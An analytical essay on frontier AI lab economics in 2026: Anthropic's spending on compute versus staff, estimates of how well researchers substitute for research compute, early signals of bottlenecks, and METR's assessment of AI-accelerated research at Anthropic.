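Besides expensive short-term compute, the filing attributes the third-quarter loss to a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that excluding stock pay and the donations, Anthropic's operating margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third, largely because of the short-term compute.

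Sacra's figure for compute and infrastructure and the staff costs from the pay section allow a rough division of the quarter's expenses.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $9.9 billion | 57% |
| Staff | $1.7 billion | 10% |
| Donation matching | $2.0 billion | 11% |
| Everything else | $3.9 billion | 22% |

The compute line combines research, final training and serving customers. The staff line covers all employees, including salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. Data is probably in the last line, along with costs such as marketing, so you can't tell even from Anthropic's own accounts whether it spends more on data or on researchers.

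Anthropic's compute spending fell from about $1.49 per dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to 58 cents a year later. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure spending rose by 382% over that year, which implies that it was about $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when revenue was $1.4 billion. Compute made up more than half of all expenses in the first nine months of 2026, which implies that Anthropic spent at least 45 cents on it per dollar of revenue in the first half of the year.

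Anthropic's ratio of compute spending to revenue fell because revenue grew twelvefold while compute spending grew nearly fivefold. A lab pays for much of its research before the resulting model earns anything, so rapid sales growth can reduce the ratio even during a severe shortage. GPU rents rose over the same period, and Anthropic was buying chips at short notice, which suggests that compute had not become less scarce for the company.

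### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Of the $895.4 billion in commitments, $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, according to MarketWatch. Another $377.7 billion is due by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. The amount owed to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between Anthropic's first filing and the amendment a week later. The $6.8 billion increase is about as much as Anthropic spent on compute in 2025.

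Even so, the commitments may not cover next year's needs. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). At that pace, Anthropic would spend roughly $100 billion in the year to September 2027, about $30 billion more than it has committed to pay. It would have to buy more compute later, perhaps again at short notice, or let its compute grow more slowly. The comparison is rough because payments can fall due before or after the company uses the chips.

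Money doesn't seem to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offered 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56–63 billion before fees.

Anthropic can also use chips bought with investors' money. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) describes how investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys racks of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the investors, who can claim the racks if Anthropic stops paying. The chip company Broadcom, which profits when labs use more TPUs, guarantees much of the debt. Investors who lent $4.5 billion without this guarantee receive 8.5% interest, compared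 with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part. Lenders provided another $15.2 billion for data centres.

Hutcheson concludes that financing is unlikely to limit frontier compute soon. The way chips are financed may also tilt a lab's spending towards compute, because lenders can seize and resell chips but have no such security when they fund salaries. A lab with little cash might find it easier to lease another $1 billion of chips than to pay another $1 billion in salaries, even if the researchers would contribute more to progress.

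### When staff took up to half of the cost

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing a few important models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Anthropic's lower figure of 10% does not necessarily mean that staff's share has fallen, because the two figures measure different things.

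The older estimate covered the cost of developing a single model, including staff, wear on the chips and electricity, but not the cost of serving customers or running the rest of the company. The closest equivalent in newer accounts is spending on staff as a share of combined spending on staff and R&D compute. This share was 25% at MiniMax, 28% at Z.ai and at most 41% at Anthropic in 2025. The Anthropic figure is an upper bound because Epoch AI's staff figure includes other costs. If Anthropic used half of its compute for R&D in the third quarter of 2026, its share was about 26%. All these figures include employees who do no research, so the share for research staff alone would be smaller.

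The staff share also depends heavily on how much compute an analyst assumes went to experiments. Suppose a model's final run costs $30 million, experiments cost another $30 million and researchers cost $40 million, so staff account for 40% of the total. If experiments instead cost nine times as much as the final run, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, compute comes to $300 million and the staff share falls to 12%. Cottier and colleagues assumed a much lower ratio, so part of the apparent fall in the staff share may come from better information about how labs use their chips.

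### What a growing share can mean

When the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is 1, a lab that can buy freely always spends the same share of its budget on each. If GPU rental prices double, it uses half as many GPU-hours and spends the same amount on them. The looser model from the first section has this elasticity, with weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, so a lab that fitted it would spend 55% of its research budget on labour whatever researchers or chips cost.

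Real labs seem to spend much less than that on people. The weights may be wrong, or labs may be unable to hire all the researchers they want at current pay. A shortage of chips would not explain the gap, because a lab that can't get enough chips spends less on them than it would like. AI agents may also already do some of the labour, such as writing code, and their cost appears in the accounts as compute.

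With any other elasticity, prices can change the shares. The table shows a lab that divides $10 billion a year between compute and researchers. The lab initially spends $6 billion on compute at $2 per GPU-hour, and researchers' pay stays the same.

| Change | Elasticity | Rent per GPU-hour | Compute's share | GPU-hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | $2 | 60% | 3.0 billion |
| Rent halves | 1 | $1 | 60% | 6.0 billion |
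| Rent halves | 1.5 | $1 | 68% | 6.8 billion |
| Rent doubles | 0.5 | $4 | 68% | 1.7 billion |
| A new method needs more compute | Any | $2 | 68% | 3.4 billion |

If rents halve and the elasticity is 1.5, compute's share rises to 68% even though compute is much more plentiful. The lab replaces some of its researchers with experiments and ends up with more than twice as many GPU-hours. If rents double and the elasticity is 0.5, the share also rises to 68%, but the lab has 43% fewer GPU-hours. It can't easily replace chips with researchers, so it lets some researchers go to pay for chips.

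In the last row, neither price has changed. Perhaps the lab has adopted a training method that lets a model practise each task thousands of times, or has started using AI agents for engineering. OpenAI's internal coding inference grew so quickly in 2026 that this kind of change could be large. An observer needs the rent and the number of GPU-hours, as well as the share, to tell the three cases apart.

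Accounting differences can also make compute's share of spending appear to change when it hasn't. Epoch AI estimates that compute made up 70% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, but its share was only 57% in the third quarter of 2026. The 2025 estimate started from a reported loss before interest, tax and depreciation, a figure that often excludes stock pay. Without stock pay and the donation charge, compute's share in the third quarter was 69%, almost the same as in 2025. Because rents had risen, the similar shares might suggest an elasticity close to 1, but Anthropic's methods, sales and mix of chips had also changed.

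### Chips that customers could have used

How a lab divides its compute between research and customers can be more informative than how it divides its spending between compute and staff. Researchers and customers compete for the same chips, so a lab's managers must think an experiment is worth at least the income the lab forgoes by running it.

Anthropic's 2025 figures give a rough idea of how much revenue a lab gives up when it uses compute for experiments instead of customers. The company earned $4.5 billion in revenue with $2.7 billion of inference compute, or $1.67 for each dollar of compute. If a GPU-hour cost $2.35, an hour of serving customers would have brought in about $3.92. An experiment that used the hour instead would have to be worth at least that much, not just the $2.35 the chip cost, and it might be worth far more.

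The calculation works only if customers would have bought the extra hours at the same price. That was plausible in the spring of 2026. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) concluded that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet demand. If demand were weaker, the lab might have to cut its prices to sell the extra hours, and the true lower limit would be less than $3.92.

Usage limits don't show that a lab gave up sales. Refusing a subscriber's next request saves the lab money, because heavier use raises the provider's costs but not the monthly fee, as Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains. The lab loses income only if the subscriber cancels or would have paid for a bigger plan. Turning away a company that pays per token is much better evidence of lost sales, but outsiders rarely see it happen. Labs can also free up chips by answering easy questions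 with smaller models, which reduces the quality of some answers without reducing sales.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models from their own data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the labs may be unable to move those chips to research, so counting them as inference could overstate how much compute a lab chose to give to customers.

The price a lab pays for additional chips can also set a lower limit on how much it values its experiments. Suppose Anthropic rents extra chips short-term at $6 an hour to serve customers while it runs experiments on chips that cost $2.35 an hour under a long contract. It could rent fewer extra chips if it stopped its least valuable experiments and used those chips to serve customers. If it continues those experiments, it must value them at $6 an hour or more. Like the argument from forgone sales,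 this one works only if the lab can move chips freely between the two uses.

A high lower limit doesn't necessarily mean that research is going well. Managers may keep experiments running because they fear that rivals will overtake them, so the value includes future sales as well as progress in AI. The limit can also change for reasons unrelated to research. Nolan reports that lower prices for new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million. If prices fall faster than the cost of serving a request, each GPU-hour earns less from customers, so a lab gives up less by keeping it for research.

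Labs may soon give more of their compute to research. In the podcast interview *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), the founder of SemiAnalysis discusses a shift from inference to training as AI systems come closer to improving themselves. This shift would show that labs valued research compute very highly if they gave up sales to companies still willing to pay high prices per token. If customer demand had already weakened, labs might just be using chips they had already agreed to pay for.

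## Can pay and compute prices show whether researchers can make up for scarce compute?

A lab that is short of chips could hire more researchers. How far this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and research compute, which past prices can help estimate. If researchers became more expensive relative to compute, and labs responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two inputs probably replace each other easily.

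Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* applies this idea to four labs and gets opposite answers depending on whether it measures compute in calculations or experiments.

### What the elasticity implies

Whitfill and Wu assume that research effort follows a constant-elasticity formula:

research effort = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

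K is research compute, L is research labour, σ is the elasticity, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ), which is the looser model from the first section.

The table shows how much research effort grows when a lab adds labour but no compute. Both inputs have equal weight and start at 1.

| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
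|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain |
| 0.61 | 2.1 times | 2.9 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |

If a lab doubles its staff, effort rises by 36% at an elasticity of 0.61 and by 47% at 2.58, a small difference. The elasticity matters far more for a lab that could run thousands of AI researchers for every human one. When it is below 1, adding labour cannot raise effort past a ceiling, which at 0.61 is just under three times the starting level.

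### From prices to an elasticity

If a lab gets the same return from the last dollar it spends on each input, the constant-elasticity formula implies:

K ÷ L = [γ ÷ (1 − γ) × w ÷ r]^σ

Here w is the cost of a researcher and r is the rental price of a unit of calculation. If w ÷ r doubles, the lab uses 2^σ times as much compute per researcher. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line with slope σ, which a regression can estimate:

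ln(K ÷ L) = a + σ × ln(w ÷ r) + e

Each observation is one lab in one year. The constant a differs between labs, so it accounts for lasting differences in how they work, and e is the variation that prices don't explain.

The regression has 27 observations, but the periods listed in the paper add up to 25: DeepMind in 2014–2024, OpenAI in 2016–2024, Anthropic in 2022–2024 and DeepSeek in 2023–2024. Much of the data is estimated.

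| Variable | Main source | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | PitchBook's counts of all staff | Researchers are a constant share of staff |
| Cost of a researcher | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018), otherwise job adverts, visa records and salary websites | Salary is 40% of total pay |
| Rental price | Epoch AI's GPU prices, adjusted for chip speed | Each lab pays its cloud provider's normal rate |
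| Research compute | Epoch AI's estimates of training compute | Research uses a third as much compute as training |

The estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When pay doubles relative to the price of compute, labs use about six times as much compute per researcher, so compute and researchers look like strong substitutes. Allowing for errors in the data raises the standard error to 0.66, but the estimate is still more than two standard errors above 1.

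### Counting experiments instead of calculations

Researchers may not care about calculations as such. If an idea has to work in the largest models, they need to test it at something near that scale, and a useful experiment grows as frontier models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore replace K in the formula with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run:

E = x × K ÷ T

T is the compute the lab uses to train its frontier models. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of that size, x is 1,000. The regression gains one term:

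ln(K ÷ L) = a + σ × ln(w ÷ r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + e

The estimated elasticity, σ, is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, which rises to 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. σ can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

The answer reverses because computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, while each frontier-scale experiment became more expensive. A hypothetical lab shows how the same history can support both results.

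| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a researcher per year | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Cost of a unit of calculation | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Units in a near-frontier experiment | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Cost of a near-frontier experiment | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Units of calculation per researcher | 200,000 | 20 million |
| Experiments per researcher | 2 | 2 |
| Compute's share of spending | 29% | 67% |

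If compute is measured in calculations, researchers became 20 times as expensive relative to compute, and the lab responded by using 100 times as much compute per researcher, which implies an elasticity of substitution of about 1.5. If compute is measured in experiments, researchers became relatively cheaper. A researcher cost as much as five experiments at first and one later, but the lab still ran two experiments per researcher, which implies an elasticity of zero. Compute's growing share of spending is consistent with both estimates.

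Prices for using AI models have diverged in a similar way. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of running the best available models rose by a factor of three to 18 a year, because they were larger and did more reasoning.

### Do experiments have to grow with frontier models?

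Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and check. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which pretraining algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale. A lab that ran only small experiments might miss much of that progress.

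Whitfill and Wu also argue that if raw calculation were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute (K) and assumed it was a third of training compute (T) for every lab and year. With T on the right-hand side of the equation, only headcount remains to be explained on the left. An estimate near zero then shows only that headcount was barely related to relative prices after controlling for training compute. It shows almost nothing about experiments, because the assumed ratio keeps their number constant. They acknowledge in a footnote that this assumption could make the frontier-experiment estimate badly wrong.

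### How sturdy are the estimates?

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample or method | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
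| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 is below 1, so calculating compute prices differently changes the finding from substitutes to weak complements. From 2020 onwards, the years most like the present, the raw-compute estimate is too imprecise to distinguish substitutes from complements. With only four labs, the standard errors are also unreliable.

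The fixed ratio of research to training compute is the weakest assumption. It came from a report about OpenAI in 2024, whereas Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's experiments and other research that year used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs. One critic calculated that the paper's method puts the cost of OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million, when the company spent at least $1 billion. A constant error in the ratio doesn't affect the result, because the regression uses only changes, but a change in the ratio could alter the estimated elasticity. If research compute in the invented lab had fallen tenfold relative to frontier training, experiments per researcher would have dropped from 2 to 0.2 as experiments became more expensive, and the elasticity would be 1.4 instead of zero.

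The regression is also reliable only if labs can freely adjust their staff and compute in response to pay and rents. Headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024, and a lab growing that fast may be unable to hire and train everyone it wants. It then has more compute per researcher than it would choose at current prices, and slow hiring may look like substitution in the regression. During the chip shortage of 2023, by contrast, labs may have wanted more compute than they could get at the posted price, so their purchases would understate how readily they would have replaced people with chips.

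Prices also respond to demand. If a new training method makes researchers better at using large clusters, labs will offer researchers more pay and also buy more chips for each of them, and in the regression the higher pay will look like the cause of the extra chips. To correct for this, Whitfill and Wu used only the changes in relative prices that local wages for skilled workers could predict, and their results barely changed. The correction assumes that local wages affect a lab's research only through what the lab pays, which is doubtful in a city where AI labs' own hiring helps set those wages.

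Better algorithms also complicate the estimate, because they let a lab get more out of each calculation. If the invented lab's algorithms became ten times as efficient, useful compute per researcher grew 1,000-fold while its relative price fell 200-fold, so the elasticity would be 1.3 rather than 1.5. This correction moves the raw-compute estimate towards 1, but it doesn't affect the frontier-experiment estimate if the same algorithms also make frontier training more efficient.

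### The argument from history

In online debates about compute bottlenecks, critics pointed out that labs' compute has grown far more than their staff. If the two were strong complements, labour would have become the bottleneck long ago and extra chips would now be nearly useless. For example, if compute grew a million-fold and labour a hundredfold, starting from equal shares of spending, the formula with an elasticity of 0.61 implies that a lab minimising its costs would now spend about 0.3% of its research budget on compute, whereas real labs spend most of theirs on it.

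This is a strong objection to low elasticities of substitution between researchers and raw calculation, including those that forecasters borrow from manufacturing, where 0.7 is a common estimate for machines and workers. The objection is much weaker if the input that matters is experiments. Frontier training runs have also grown enormously, so the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run may have changed little.

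Another objection is that most people would expect a lab with all of OpenAI's chips to make much slower progress if its researchers thought a tenth as fast as OpenAI's. Researchers who thought ten times as fast as OpenAI's should then speed progress up, unless the benefit of faster thinking happens to run out at exactly the present human level.

Defenders of the bottleneck view reply that researchers' demand for compute shows which side of that limit labs are on. In the example lab with 60,000 GPUs, 100 researchers working at a tenth of normal speed could keep only 10,000 GPUs busy, so they would have no reason to ask for more. Real researchers, including those Forethought interviewed, do ask for more, so a shortage of ideas is not leaving labs with spare chips.

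The reply is weaker than it seems. Researchers usually don't pay for the chips they request, so they may want more even when the extra experiments are worth less than the chips cost to rent. If their requests do show that compute is valuable, high pay suggests that labour is valuable too. Both could hardly be true if research needed compute and labour in fixed proportions, because there would normally be more of one than could be used. High pay and requests for more compute are therefore evidence against an elasticity of substitution of exactly zero, but they are compatible with 0.5 as well as 2.5. Pay is also weak evidence because labs bid for researchers partly to keep them from rivals.

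### Does compute count for only 20%?

Another approach assumes the elasticity of substitution and estimates how much each input contributes. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, used a model with an elasticity of 1 in which a 1% increase in compute raises AI research output by 0.2% and a 1% increase in labour raises it by 0.8%. Doubling compute alone would then raise output by only 15%.

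The 0.2 is an output elasticity, so it can't be compared with 2.58 or −0.10. It comes from 2017 data on the US scientific research and development services industry, not from AI labs. Douglas and Verstyuk found that employees received about 80% of the value the industry added, and assigned the remaining 20% to computing. But the industry includes a lot of research unrelated to AI, and the 20% also has to cover buildings and other equipment.

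The model fits some long-run trends well. Computing resources doubled about every two years, while AI papers and patents doubled about every ten, as the model predicts if it takes five doublings of compute to double output. But scores on AI benchmarks improved much faster. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest the compute devoted to AI grew faster than computing in general.

Their method gives very different numbers for AI labs. Based on staff's share of combined spending on staff and R&D compute, the output elasticity of compute would be 0.75 at MiniMax and 0.72 at Z.ai. These figures would not show whether researchers can make up for scarce chips, because the model assumes the answer. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) made the same assumption but tested it by inferring the elasticity of substitution from the share of research spending that went to compute.

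### What 2026 has added

Research in 2026 has clarified the question but not settled it. Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and their co-authors call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They would prefer an experiment in which a lab randomly varied how much labour and compute its teams received, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to reduce the cost. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also argue for experiments because the existing data and assumptions are unreliable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, finds it unclear whether research experiments need more compute as frontier training runs grow.

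The most recent figure, an elasticity of 0.61, is an assumption. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes it from an Epoch AI model of automation and tries values from 0 to 0.83. In the paper's simulations, knowing the elasticity exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs. This result doesn't show that a shortage of experiments is unimportant, because the elasticity describes how well AI researchers running on inference compute can replace human ones, and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need.

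### When AI supplies the labour

Once AI can do a researcher's work, Whitfill and Wu write research labour as:

L = H + A × I ÷ c

H is human labour, I is inference compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and c is the compute needed to do one researcher's work when A is 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) likewise treats AI labour as compute multiplied by efficiency.

Suppose an AI system that does research needs 10 GPUs all year. At $2.35 per GPU-hour it costs about $206,000, and if rents double it costs $412,000. Either way, it costs as much as 10 GPUs used for experiments. At $1.28 million a year, a human researcher costs as much as 62 GPUs at the lower rent and 31 at the higher one. A compute shortage therefore makes human researchers cheaper relative to experiments but leaves the relative price of AI researchers unchanged. As AI takes over the work, we will learn less from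 rents and salaries about substitution between researchers and compute.

AI agents also make labs' accounts harder to interpret. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025. If a lab now replaces 100 engineers with agents, its headcount falls and its compute rises. A regression on those figures would count that as substituting compute for labour, even if the lab ran no more experiments.

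How much a lab gains from better AI researchers depends on which of the two results is closer to the truth. Suppose a lab uses 50,000 GPUs for experiments and 10,000 for AI researchers, and a new algorithm makes the AI researchers ten times as efficient. If σ is 2.58, the lab can keep all 10,000 GPUs on AI researchers, and the tenfold increase in labour raises research effort 4.6-fold with the equal weights used earlier. If σ is zero, the extra labour is no use without more experiments, so the lab can do the same amount of thinking with 1,000 GPUs and move the other 9,000 to experiments, which raises research effort by at most 18%.

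Whitfill and Wu conclude that AI could set off an intelligence explosion without more chips if σ is above 1, provided that ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. They consider this implausible if σ is below 1, because a fixed supply of experiments would hold progress back. But a lab might be able to run more experiments on the same chips if it stopped making its frontier models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues cite a rate for pretraining at which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the same chips could run three times as many experiments at that capability level after one year and nine times as many after two.

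## How would the signals behave before the scarce input changes?

How early prices would signal a change in the scarce input depends on how easily labs can replace one input with another. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute range from about zero to 2.58. If the true value is near zero, GPUs could keep nearly all their value until shortly before a lab had too many of them.

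### From 60 blocks of GPUs to 160

Suppose the example lab keeps its 100 researchers while its compute grows, and count that compute in blocks of 1,000 GPUs. The lab starts with 60 blocks, receives five more each month and has 160 after 20 months. If both inputs have equal weight, then:

value of one more block ÷ value of one more researcher = (researchers ÷ blocks)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

| Month | Blocks | Ratio at elasticity 1 | Ratio at 0.5 | Ratio at 0.1 |
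|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 165 |
| 4 | 80 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 9.3 |
| 6 | 90 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 110 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| 12 | 120 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 160 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.009 |

Researchers become the scarcer input after month 8 in every column, but the change is much more abrupt when the elasticity is low. The ratio takes about six months to fall from 2 to 1 at an elasticity of 0.5, and about six weeks at 0.1. Under the fixed recipe there is no warning, because the value of another block drops at 100 blocks from a whole project to nothing.

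Outsiders can't observe this ratio. A GPU price is closer to the value of compute alone, which is harder to interpret. By month 6, the value of another block has fallen by about 30% at both elasticities. Over the next six months, it falls by another 25% if the elasticity is 0.5, but by 81% if the elasticity is 0.1. Someone who had seen only the first six months couldn't tell which decline would follow.

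Hiring could give an earlier sign than the price of compute. Suppose a project lasts three months and is worth $10 million, and a researcher costs $500,000 for that time. Another researcher is worth hiring once they add 0.05 projects. At an elasticity of 0.1, that happens at 74 blocks, about five months before researchers become the scarcer input. If the lab does hire, that change will come later than in the table, which assumes the lab never has more than 100 researchers.

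Market prices would probably give less warning than these figures suggest. GPU rents depend on demand from every buyer, so one lab with too many chips would hardly affect them. Rents would fall noticeably only if several large labs had too many at about the same time, or if other customers also cut back.

### Putting 60,000 idle GPUs to work

With 160 blocks and the fixed recipe, the lab runs 100 projects and leaves 60 blocks idle. If it gets an AI system that can do the work of 60 researchers, output rises from 100 projects to 160 with no new chips. If each AI researcher needs 10 GPUs, all 60 need 600, which is less than one block. The same system would add nothing at a lab with 60 blocks and 100 researchers, because that lab already has people waiting for chips.

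The jump is smaller if the inputs can partly replace each other. At an elasticity of 0.5, the lab already gets the equivalent of 123 projects from its 160 blocks, since its researchers find some use for the extra chips. The AI system then raises output by 30% instead of 60%.

Most labs with 60,000 idle GPUs would soon rent them out, as SpaceX did, and take them back when they had a better use for them. If the lease had a 90-day exit clause, like SpaceX's lease to Anthropic, a lab could greatly increase its research compute within a few months. Its tenant would lose the same chips, so the industry would gain less compute than the lab.

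### Early signs of three changes

The delays in this table are rough inferences from equipment lead times and the example lab. Nobody has measured them.

| Change in the scarce input | First signal | Likely delay before the change | False alarm that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| From chips to power | Orders for turbines and transformers grow much faster than their makers' output | Two years or more | Buyers place duplicate orders |
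| From compute to people | Experiments wait less time for chips while the lab recruits more researchers | Six weeks to six months | New chips arrive just as the lab expands for other reasons |
| From human to AI researchers | AI agents use a growing share of research compute | Unknown, perhaps several months | Agents write code that nobody needed |

Chips waiting in storage are a late sign of a power shortage, because power is already the limit at the sites they were meant for. Orders for electrical equipment are an earlier sign. In 2025, large transformers took about two and a half years to arrive, so companies had to order them long before their chips came. But equipment makers also supply factories and ordinary power grids, and their order books don't show which orders are for AI.

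Even idle chips can wrongly suggest that chips are no longer the scarce input. Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in at the end of 2025, yet two months later cloud companies told TSMC that they were short of silicon. If companies with spare power quickly buy or rent the idle chips, the problem is local to the company that had them, but if no one can use them, the shortage of power is more general.

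When people become the scarce input, the best early evidence is the lab's own queue of experiments, which outsiders can't see. Outsiders might notice the lab renting out chips while it advertises more research jobs. Returned chips alone are weak evidence of a shortage of people. Anthropic was returning chips in November 2026, but it had also moved technical staff to alignment and related work. A lab that had just run short of people to improve its models would be unlikely to move so many of them to other work unless it had decided to slow down.

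### Workers without a wage

A lab that hires 1,000 engineers has to advertise, negotiate pay and apply for visas, but it can add 1,000 AI agents just by moving some chips from other uses. It doesn't buy the agents' labour from anyone, so there is no price for outsiders to see.

The cost of running AI agents may also be too small to notice. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. If each agent kept one GPU busy all year at $2.35 an hour, together they would cost about $620 million. That is less than 2% of a year's compute spending at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, and less than a tenth of the cost of its 5,300 employees.

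Average pay may not reveal the change either, since senior researchers' pay could rise enough to hide a fall in juniors' pay.

GPU rents have the opposite problem, because they may rise for several reasons at once. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes coding agents as both an enormous source of revenue and the tool driving the acceleration of AI research. A better agent therefore attracts customers and speeds up research at about the same time, and both increase demand for chips.

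Outsiders also see a lab's best models late. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The steady acceleration appears only when the company's unreleased models are included.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on this hidden change comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR, which took no payment, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

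The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

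METR guesses that AI labour accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. Other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

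A faster-growing index doesn't by itself show that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around when labs developed reasoning models and made more use of reinforcement learning. New training methods can produce an acceleration of about this size. To rule them out, an analyst would need to know where each improvement came from.

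METR may have had evidence of this kind, but the public can't check it. According to Bot Mutiny, the material Anthropic redacted included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Without the redacted analysis, outsiders can't tell whether compute, people or something else came closest to being a bottleneck.

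Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions, which gives it some reason to be polite, but it still disclosed how much Anthropic had removed.

The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. *My picture of the present in AI* had estimated that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because progress depends on much more than engineering. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. If specialists underestimated the change as it happened, market prices probably did not reveal it to everyone else.

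Asking staff doesn't solve the problem. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic employees of a roughly twelvefold boost, close to her own guess of tenfold. But in May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks exactly what the company's survey question was and how long people spent answering it.

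### Claude leads 26% of the work

Anthropic has tried to measure AI labour directly. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the share Claude led had been below 1% in February.

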